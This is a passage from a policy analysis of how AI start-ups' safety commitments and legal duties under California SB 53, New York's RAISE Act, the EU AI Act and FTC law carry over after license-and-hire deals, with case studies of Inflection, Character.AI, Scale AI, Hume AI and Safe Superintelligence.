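A legislature can attach duties to a model regardless of who holds it. The American statutes mostly attach them to whoever trained the model, while EU law attaches them mainly to whoever puts it on the market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that governments which broadly agree on regulating advanced AI still disagree on key definitions and scope. Those definitions largely determine who has safety duties after a license-and-hire deal.

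#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

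All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Most of the requirements apply only when a developer meets both the computing and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Only large frontier developers face the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

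Staff departures do not change the start-up's legal obligations. Under the act, it remains the model's developer because it "has trained" the model, even if nobody who trained it still works there. If it is a large developer, it must still comply with its framework. It can amend the framework, including to weaken its commitments, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

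A start-up that licenses unreleased weights to an incumbent seems to "deploy" the model, because the definition covers letting another company use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. The start-up might therefore owe a transparency report before the handover. But the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and an incumbent that plans to keep training the model could rely on that exception.

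The incumbent does not become a frontier developer just by receiving weights, since it has trained nothing. If it trains the model further, it is unclear whether it becomes one. One part of the definition counts the computing used in the original run together with any later fine-tuning (additional training that adapts an existing model). Another part refers to how much computing "the person has used", which suggests that only the incumbent's own share counts.

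This uncertainty matters less for companies such as Google that train their own frontier models. They are already frontier developers, and they must publish a transparency report when they deploy "a new frontier model", with no requirement that they trained it. But the framework has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the act doesn't specify whether these include licensed models.

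The revenue test includes the revenue of a company's affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it. If an incumbent buys a start-up that has trained a frontier model, the incumbent's revenue counts toward the start-up's total and the start-up immediately becomes a large frontier developer, whereas a minority stake without control adds no revenue. Because a license-and-hire deal avoids control, it avoids a set of safety duties as well as merger review, although nothing suggests that companies have chosen the structure for that reason.

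The license fee may instead bring a start-up under the act's duties for large frontier developers. The act doesn't define gross revenue, but licensing income ordinarily counts, so a start-up with small sales that received more than $500 million for a license could become a large frontier developer the following January, just after losing the staff who could carry out those duties.

Many start-ups in these deals would fall below the computing threshold anyway. Inflection said training its second model, released in late 2023, took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The thresholds may change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the choices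 California faces early in implementation.

#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under an early version of the bill, the "A" print published by the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the responsible developer. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* shows that this clause was still in the bill when it went to the governor.

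New York has since removed the clause on transfers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them in March 2026. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the first version and replaces it with definitions very close to California's. The responsible developer is now whoever trained the model, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

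Removing the clause makes little difference to license-and-hire deals. The clause would have applied only if the seller kept no rights, so it would have covered an outright sale of a model but not the usual deal, in which the start-up grants a non-exclusive license and keeps ownership.

Two other changes matter more. The early bill identified large developers by whether they had spent over $100 million in total on computing, while the enacted test uses revenue. Start-ups often spend heavily before they earn much, so the enacted test leaves out some that the bill would have covered. The early bill also counted models made by "knowledge distillation", training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, as frontier models. Under that definition, an incumbent that distilled a licensed frontier model would have produced another frontier model. The enacted definition doesn't mention distillation.

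In place of the transfer clause, the act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to renew it every two years, and also whenever ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement materially changes. A non-exclusive license doesn't transfer ownership, so it wouldn't trigger a renewal on that ground. The sale of a stake may require a new filing, because a privately held developer has to list everyone who owns 5% or more. The departure of most of the staff would not require one unless it included one of the three people named as contacts. The office could therefore learn that an incumbent had bought 8% of a lab but not that the lab's safety team had left.

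The attorney general can sue large developers for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office that receives the disclosure statements can also take action on its own, after notice and a hearing, against a developer that doesn't file one, files false information or fails to pay its share of the office's costs. The act gives private parties no right to sue, and it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. After a license-and-hire deal, a start-up could blame the company running the model, which could in turn blame the company that trained it.

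#### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. This is the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

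A start-up that has put its model on the EU market remains the provider even if its staff leave and it sells a stake. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the incumbent would have to use more than 10^25. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. Under the guidelines, a company also counts as the provider if it builds a model into a product for the EU market after the original developer clearly excluded that market.

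EU law thus comes closer than the American statutes to attaching duties to the model. But if an incumbent licenses a model already on the EU market and changes it only a little, the start-up remains responsible for the model, even though the incumbent may now employ most of the people who understand it.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, but Congress may replace all the state laws. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and allow the federal government to block unsafe models.

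### When a public statement becomes enforceable

US consumer protection law can make an otherwise non-binding promise enforceable. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the White House commitments have no enforcement terms, but that a company that breaks them could face action under Section 5 because it made them publicly.

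The FTC can act against the company that made the statement and against individual executives who took part in a deception or had the authority to control it. A founder who misled customers at a start-up can therefore still be held liable after moving to an incumbent. This is one of the few liabilities that stay with a person who changes employers. It applies to past deception and doesn't oblige the founder to keep the start-up's promises at the new company. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but they can sue under similar laws in many states.

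Suppose a start-up's website still claims that "an internal safety team tests every model" after the whole team has left. The claim is now false, and the start-up could face a legal problem if customers rely on it. Deception law punishes companies whose conduct doesn't match their claims, so a company can solve the problem by promising less, in this case by deleting the sentence.

The FTC has sometimes insisted that a promise survive a change of ownership. When the online toy retailer Toysmart went bankrupt in 2000 and tried to sell its customer data, which it had promised never to share, the FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that allowed a sale only to a buyer who would abide by the privacy policy. In 2014, when Facebook was buying WhatsApp, an FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep honoring its privacy promises after the acquisition.

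Those cases would help most if a license-and-hire deal included users' data, and they are a weaker precedent for promises about safety testing. Toysmart's customers had given the company their data in return for its promise, and the FTC could trace that data to the buyer. A promise to test for catastrophic risks mainly protects people who may never have used the product or read the website, so it is harder to show that the promise affected a consumer's choice.

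The FTC is looking into AI companies' safety practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

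A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding of wrongdoing, and neither report connects the investigation to license-and-hire deals. The investigation is relevant because it could show how far the FTC will go in treating safety as a consumer protection matter. If the FTC brings a case, any resulting order could matter more than the original statement, because FTC orders usually bind a company's "successors and assigns", words missing from both the White House and Seoul commitments. An incumbent that takes a non-exclusive license and hires some staff would still have a good argument that it is neither a successor nor an assign.

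### An invented example: the 100-person lab

Imagine a lab with 100 employees that is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It earned $60 million last year and has just finished training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which it has not released. It has made five commitments:

1. It signed the Seoul commitments.
2. Its voluntary safety framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release.
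3. Its certificate of incorporation names the safe development of AI as its public benefit.
4. Its contract with an outside evaluator gives the evaluator 30 days with each model before the lab releases it.
5. It has statutory duties under California's SB 53 as a frontier developer.

In December 2026 an incumbent hires 90 of the employees, including the whole safety team. It pays $700 million for a non-exclusive license to the weights and buys 10% of the shares. The incumbent is an ordinary corporation that trains its own frontier models, earns billions of dollars and has signed the Seoul commitments. The license contains no safety terms.

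The table shows whom each commitment binds the next day.

| Commitment | The lab, now with 10 staff | The incumbent | The 90 who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, but not legally | Only through its own signature | No |
| Safety framework | Yes, until the lab rewrites it | No; it has its own framework | Only the incumbent's framework, as employees |
| Public benefit purpose | Yes; the directors must still weigh it | No, though it can now sue the lab's directors over it | No; any who were directors lose the duty when they resign |
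| Evaluator's 30 days | Yes, for the lab's own releases | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, as a frontier developer that isn't "large" | Yes, through its own status as a large frontier developer | No separate duty |

The lab is still bound by all five. The practical result depends on what each company does with the model.

If the lab wants to release the model, it has to run the biological weapons tests without the people who designed them, hire someone who can run them, or change its framework. It must also give the evaluator 30 days. The incumbent can release the same model without waiting for the evaluator, after running whatever tests its own framework requires, which may be better or worse than the lab's. The incumbent would probably have to publish a transparency report under SB 53. The evaluator has no claim against the incumbent, and has one against the lab only if the contract's definition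 of "release" includes giving the weights to a licensee.

If the whole license fee counts as 2026 revenue, the lab had revenue of $760 million that year, above the $500 million threshold, and would become a large frontier developer in California and New York on January 1. It would then have to publish a framework and comply with it, or risk penalties. The lab, now ten people, would have a legal duty that it had accepted voluntarily when it had 100. If its revenue falls below $500 million in 2027, the duty would end after one year.

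In a full acquisition, the lab would have become an affiliate of the incumbent, and therefore a large frontier developer, as soon as the purchase closed. Its contract with the evaluator, its staff and its model would have stayed in the same company, at least until the incumbent reorganized the lab.

The lab could also have changed the outcome by including a clause in the license that required the incumbent to run the biological weapons tests and give the evaluator 30 days. This would have applied the substance of two commitments to the new user. But normally only the lab could have enforced the clause, and the incumbent had just paid the lab $700 million and owned a tenth of its shares.

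## What became of the commitments at Inflection, Character.AI, Scale AI and other start-ups

No incumbent is known to have taken on a start-up's safety promises as part of a license-and-hire deal. Inflection signed a new safety pledge after losing its team, then stopped building the kind of model the pledge covered. Character.AI, which had signed no such pledge, adopted stricter protections for children after its deal, while families were suing it. Scale AI continued to offer governments independent testing of AI models, although Meta, which develops such models, now owned 49% of it.

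### Inflection

Inflection signed the White House commitments and said that an internal safety team continuously tested its models. Almost all of its staff later left for Microsoft, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the safety team stayed because the CMA withheld the headcounts.

According to the CMA, the team from Inflection could continue the company's existing plans for consumer products at Microsoft. Their work then came under Microsoft's safety rules, and Microsoft published a safety framework in February 2025. No public document shows that Microsoft accepted any promise that only Inflection had made, such as continuous testing by a dedicated team.

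Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, turned the company toward business customers. In August 2024 TechCrunch reported that Inflection would cap free use of its chatbot Pi. In October Inflection and the chip maker Intel launched a product for businesses, and in November White told TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer trying to build next-generation models. These changes moved the company away from the products and models its safety promises covered, though they did not break any of those promises.

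The deal may not have been the only reason for the change. The CMA found that Inflection had already started an "AI studio" business for corporate customers, though its plans were at an early stage. Inflection had intended to use the model that ran Pi for those customers too. After March 2024, most of the people who could have kept improving that model worked for Microsoft.

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, which the UK government announced two months after the deal. This shows that the new managers were willing to make safety promises of their own, at least when a promise required little of them.

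The signatories of this commitment undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, according to AGORA's copy of the text. Longterm Wiki puts the eventual number of signatories at 20. Inflection appears not to have published a framework. It was not among the twelve companies with published frameworks listed in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

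Inflection could argue that it no longer built any models the commitments covered, and nobody had the power to test that claim. Its case comes closest to what the critics describe, because its pledge formally remained in place while the team that could have built a frontier model worked elsewhere.

### Character.AI

#### The founders leave Google and return

Character.AI signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The safety policy that mattered most in its early history belonged to Google, where its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked as engineers. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) describes their departure in detail. It is an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether a lawsuit against the company, its founders and Google could go ahead. At that stage, the judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations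 as true, so the order does not establish that they are.

According to those allegations, Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and asked Google to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the model's text. Google encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology, but they began work on a start-up and left in November 2021. They opened Character.AI to the public almost a year later.

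Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Garcia (2025), the plaintiff in the Florida case, cited two of Shazeer's 2023 interviews in testimony to the US Senate.

If the allegations are right, Shazeer and De Freitas stopped being bound by a Google safety policy when they resigned, almost three years before the license-and-hire deal. That deal, in August 2024, brought them back under Google's policies. They also returned with more influence. Futurism describes Shazeer as a vice president at Google DeepMind and a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model. No public evidence shows whether their return made Google more willing to take risks.

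#### The claims against Google

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and became intensely attached to a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Setzer died five months before the license deal, so the deal cannot have caused his death, but the case bears on who is responsible for a start-up's product after its founders leave.

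Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding its misconduct. Judge Anne Conway kept Google in the case. She also rejected, at that stage, the defendants' argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, according to *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). She dismissed only a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

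The surviving claims against Google included one for liability as a component maker and one for aiding and abetting. Under product liability law, a company that supplies part of a product can sometimes be liable for harm the finished product causes. Garcia's lawyer told Law360 that the ruling allowed such a claim over the technology underlying the app. For aiding and abetting, Garcia had to show that Google knew about the wrongdoing and substantially helped it.

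Judge Conway inferred from warnings inside Google before the founders left that the company may have known about the problems, and from its later sale of cloud computing services to Character.AI that it may have helped. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that this reasoning has a weakness, because the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to correct the problems. Evidence of corrections might have changed the result later in the case.

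Both theories could rest on events before the license and rehiring of August 2024: Google's work on the original technology, the 2021 warnings and a May 2023 cloud agreement. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an incumbent becomes responsible for a start-up's product by licensing its model and hiring its staff.

Garcia had more difficulty suing the founders. They argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction were missing. She relied on an exception for people who are the "alter ego" of a company. Owning and running the company isn't enough to meet this test. A plaintiff must allege facts showing that the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Both founders were still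 defendants when the case settled, but the test shows how much a corporation normally shields the people who leave it.

The order also corrects two points about the deal. The license is formally non-exclusive, but the defendants told the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in April 2025 that only Google held one. Google's investment was a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, which Google received in 2023 in exchange for cloud services and gave up around the time of the deal. Google said it had no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. That is hard to reconcile with Hutchinson's account of a direct investment, unless Hutchinson meant the note.

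#### Stricter rules, a settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI stopped building its own large models after its founders left, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2024. It kept running its app. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers with tighter limits on romantic and sensitive content, and it later added reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks.

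Character.AI thus became more restrictive with children after its founders left than it had been under them. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that safety must decline at a company after such a deal. But Character.AI was responding to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, which would have put pressure on the founders too. The order of events doesn't show whether they would have acted sooner, later or not at all.

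On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Character.AI, both founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the agreement in principle still needed final terms and court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. The parties did not announce how much each defendant would pay, and no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

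Kentucky's attorney general sued the next day. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes a five-count complaint against the company, Shazeer and De Freitas. The state alleges that Character.AI marketed its product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation. The suit shows how a state can try to hold founders to a start-up's public assurances after they have moved to an incumbent.

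*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) reported that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy after several lawsuits and serious trouble earning revenue. Bot Mutiny identifies the filing as Chapter 11, which lets a US company keep operating while it tries to reorganize its debts.

The separation between the two companies matters more if the start-up goes bankrupt. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the start-up, and people with unpaid claims have to share its assets with its other creditors. A state can usually continue an enforcement suit, but it can't collect a money penalty outside the bankruptcy process. The pause doesn't normally protect former founders or an incumbent. Google wouldn't necessarily lose what it paid for either, because US bankruptcy law lets a licensee keep its rights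 to most intellectual property if the bankrupt owner tries to abandon the license.

#### Did the deal spread responsibility or blur it?

The deal did little to extend legal responsibility to Google. The claims against Google could rest on its earlier ties to Character.AI, and Google maintained that the two companies were "entirely separate". The deal may still have made Google a more likely target, because it made the founders Google employees and showed how much Google valued the technology. The families obtained a settlement that included Google, which had by far the most money of the defendants.

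In practice, the deal blurred responsibility for the product. The people who had designed the app now worked for a company that denied any part in running it, while the company that ran it had to make it safer without them. Press reports at the time said that most of the $2.7 billion license fee would go to buying out Character.AI's investors. If so, that money left the company before it faced the suits. Creditors can sometimes recover payments that left a company unable to pay its debts, but such claims are slow and uncertain.

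### Scale AI

#### An independent evaluator with a developer as part owner

In February 2025, after signing the White House commitments, Scale AI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing advanced AI. The agreement gave the company a role that affected safety more directly than the pledge did. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

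Under the agreement, the institute and Scale's research lab would jointly design tests in subjects such as math, reasoning and coding. Developers could then volunteer their models for testing by Scale before release and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale's lab had already helped build WMDP, a test of whether models hold knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scale argued that the arrangement would save governments the cost of building their own testing facilities because "independent entities conduct the technical testing".

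Meta made its deal with Scale four months later. Summer Yue, the research director whom Scale had quoted in the announcement, followed Alexandr Wang to Meta and became director of alignment at its superintelligence lab. Her move fits both main views of these deals, because Scale lost a leader of its evaluation work and Meta gained someone whose job was to make its models safer.

Scale's agreement with the government does not appear to have ended. In October 2025, Scale AI (2025) announced a similar partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, covering joint research, new tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a post from May 2026, still presented the company as a partner of CAISI and called for outside evaluators to become the "backbone" of a national testing system.

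These accounts, which are Scale's own, show that the company kept the role, but not how much testing it did after the Meta deal or whether any developer submitted an unreleased model. In the May post, Scale objected that developers control what gets tested and disclosed. It named Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba as model makers but did not mention Meta, which owned nearly half of Scale.

Because of that ownership, Scale might choose tests that suit Meta's models or be reluctant to publish a damaging result about them. Rival developers might not volunteer their unreleased models for testing, for fear that information about them would reach Meta. No public evidence shows that any of this happened. But outside evaluation depends on other people believing the results, and a conflict of interest weakens that trust even if everyone behaves well.

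Under US securities regulations, an accounting firm isn't independent of a company that holds a direct investment in the firm. Scale mentioned no equivalent condition when it announced its agreement with the US institute. Such a condition would have disqualified Scale from testing Meta's models after June 2025, but not from testing other developers' models.

Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, tried to reassure customers by saying that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Customers had no obvious way to check this promise about Scale's conduct after the deal.

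#### What the AI labs did

Scale's main business was preparing training data for the same labs whose models it offered to test. Their reaction to the deal is the best available evidence of how much they trusted Scale afterward. R&D World, citing Reuters, reported that Google and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, planned to stop using Scale.

OpenAI's response was less clear. Just after the deal, its finance chief said OpenAI would keep working with Scale and warned that labs would slow innovation if they shut each other out over acquisitions (Fortune, 2025). Days later, Metz (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out the work. OpenAI had already been relying more on other suppliers, so the Meta deal may only have sped up a decision that was under way.

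Within weeks Scale cut 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors, according to the U.S. Senate letter, which also quotes an investor who compared the company to a "gutted fish". The break with the labs may have been less complete than the senators say. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that helps AI labs refine their models, and Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among the labs that the team served. Either OpenAI and Google had kept or resumed some work with Scale, or Faisal's description of the team is out of date.

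Scale found other customers. The Pentagon awarded it a $100 million contract in September 2025 and raised it to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). In July 2026, Scale named Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as its permanent chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that the company expected its AI applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months.

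Government work gives Scale a reason to maintain its evaluation skills. But if fewer labs work with the company, it may have less access to unreleased models, which it would need for testing before release.

Meta has since hired another group of safety testers. In June 2026 the founders of Virtue AI, which tests and secures companies' AI systems, joined Meta with members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether this was a license-and-hire deal. Meta said keeping its systems safe was "foundational". The hires may well improve Meta's own models, but they also move experienced testers to a single developer from a company that could serve many.

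### Hume AI and Safe Superintelligence

Hume AI develops voice systems that respond to emotion in a person's speech. It had defined limits on this technology more precisely than most start-ups had. Through a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, it supported published ethical guidelines that listed acceptable and unacceptable uses, with principles such as consent and putting the user's emotional well-being first. Hume required its customers to follow these guidelines.

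In January 2026, WIRED reported that Google DeepMind had licensed Hume's technology and hired its chief executive, Alan Cowen, along with about seven engineers. Hume continued under a new chief executive and kept supplying its technology to other companies. Most of its organization stayed in place, so the deal weakened it less than Microsoft's deal did Inflection.

Hume could have included its guidelines in Google's license, since it already imposed them on customers by contract. But the license is private, so outsiders can't tell whether Google accepted the guidelines, negotiated different terms or relied on its own AI principles.

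Safe Superintelligence is a useful comparison because Meta hired one of its leaders without licensing its technology. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded the company in June 2024 with the single stated aim of building a safe superintelligence. They said its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had discussed buying Safe Superintelligence, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Meta instead hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, The Decoder reported. Ilya Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he had rejected Meta's offer for the company and that Gross was the only person to leave for Meta.

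The company's mission therefore stayed with the person most closely associated with it and with nearly all of the staff. A commitment can survive one departure, even a chief executive's. How many people leave, and who they are, probably matters more than whether the incumbent also takes a license.

In the same interview, Sutskever said he had come to see more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, and that the company might change its plan to go straight to superintelligence without releasing products along the way. Gradual release may be safer, but the company was reconsidering a founding promise even though almost nobody had left. If it had made a license-and-hire deal that summer, critics could easily have blamed the deal for this.

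### Adept, Groq, Poolside and Windsurf

The other start-ups had made fewer public commitments. Adept, Groq and Poolside had signed neither of the two major pledges, and none of them was on METR's 2025 list of companies with safety frameworks. They may have made promises to customers or investors in private contracts.

Adept came closest to making a public promise. When it launched in 2022, it said that building AI to use ordinary software alongside a human user was the safest path to general intelligence. This claim described its approach but gave outsiders nothing specific to check. After Amazon hired its founders in 2024, Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have required too much attention to fundraising. It turned to software agents based on its existing technology.

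A framework for testing models would have had little relevance to Groq's chips. It is more relevant to Poolside, because models that write code can help attackers as well as programmers. But Poolside's founders stayed, and the deal is too recent for any effect on its testing to be visible.

What remains of a company after a license-and-hire deal may not stay independent for long. The AI coding company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf in the same month as Google's deal, according to the U.S. Senate letter.

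### Why the cases can't prove cause

The table compares the five start-ups with the most relevant promises or histories.

| Start-up and incumbent | Promise before the deal | Who left | What the start-up did next | What the incumbent took on | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | White House commitments; continuous testing by a safety team | Almost everyone | Signed the Seoul commitments, turned to business customers and apparently published no framework | Staff and a license; no known promise | Whether any safety staff stayed; most license terms |
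| Character.AI, Google | No major pledge; public assurances to users | Both founders and several key employees | Stopped building large models, barred minors from open-ended chats, then went bankrupt | Staff and a license; later joined a settlement | Who paid what in the settlement |
| Scale AI, Meta | White House commitments; agreement to evaluate models | Chief executive, research director and other senior staff | Kept its evaluator role and moved toward business and government customers | Staff and 49% of the shares; no known promise | How much testing it did; safeguards against Meta's influence |
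| Hume AI, Google | Ethical guidelines that customers had to follow | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Continued to sell its technology | Staff and a license | Whether the license includes the guidelines |
| Safe Superintelligence, Meta (no license) | To build only safe superintelligence, shielded from commercial pressure | Chief executive | Continued under Sutskever | One executive | How it tests its models |

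Showing that a deal caused a start-up to drop a promise requires knowing what the start-up would have done without the deal. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers usually compare the start-up with similar companies that made no deal.

The Seoul commitments allow a crude version of that comparison. Six of the original 16 signatories, including Inflection, were missing from METR's list in March 2025. The other five, among them IBM, Mistral and Samsung, had not made a license-and-hire deal, so a third of the 15 signatories without a deal appeared to have missed the deadline. The critics would predict Inflection's failure to publish, but such failures were also fairly common among companies that kept their staff.

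Inflection and Scale are the only start-ups in the main deals that had signed the White House commitments, which is too few to show whether the deals made companies more likely to break their promises. Even if both had broken a comparable promise, the result most favorable to the critics, that would not rule out chance. If one in three companies breaks such a promise anyway, and the two acted independently, both would break it one time in nine even if the deals made no difference.

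The start-ups that make these deals also differ from those that don't. Inflection had trouble gaining users and raising money, which might have led it to cut safety work or stop building frontier models even without a deal. The German start-up Aleph Alpha moved away from building large general models in 2024 without any such deal. Comparing Inflection with a well-funded lab such as Anthropic would therefore not separate the effect of the deal from the effect of running short of money.

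The deals' effects are hard to isolate because other events happened around the same time. Lawsuits against Character.AI began two months after its founders returned to Google, so nobody can separate the influence of new management from that of the lawsuits. Scale's loss of customers is easier to connect to its deal, because labs began to withdraw within days and reportedly feared that Meta would learn their secrets, although OpenAI had started using other suppliers before the deal.

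Better evidence would be records, from before and after each deal, of how many people worked on safety, which tests the company ran on each model, and how often a test delayed a release. Companies rarely publish such records. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a start-up has kept testing its models or has stopped without announcing it.

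## Whether large companies are held to weaker safety standards than start-ups

The critics' case is strongest when people leave a start-up with strict safety standards for an incumbent with looser ones. Published ratings don't show such moves in the main deals so far. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all have safety frameworks, and no start-up in those deals appears to have published one. Hiring most of the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI would fit the critics' case, because both companies outscore every incumbent in the ratings described below.

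These ratings rely mainly on companies' own statements, so they are better evidence of what companies promise than of what they do. DeepMind negotiated safety conditions before Google bought it, and its history gives some idea of how long such promises last inside a large company.

### Scores on the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts try to make its model misbehave. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

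The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Among the incumbents, Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Nvidia 50%. Inflection and Scale AI each scored 37%, or 11 of the 30 points. A chart in Wang and colleagues' longer version, however, gives Scale AI 12 points.

Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Apple is one of the world's largest companies. The clearest divide was between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, and the other ten companies. The members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74%, and the others averaged 41%. Membership itself helped a company earn two of the points for sharing information, but those two are worth only about 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

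Inflection looks even weaker next to Microsoft in the detailed scores. Four of Inflection's 11 points were for labeling AI-generated audio and images, and the researchers awarded them automatically because Inflection's main models produced neither. On the other 26 indicators, Inflection earned 7 points and Microsoft 18.

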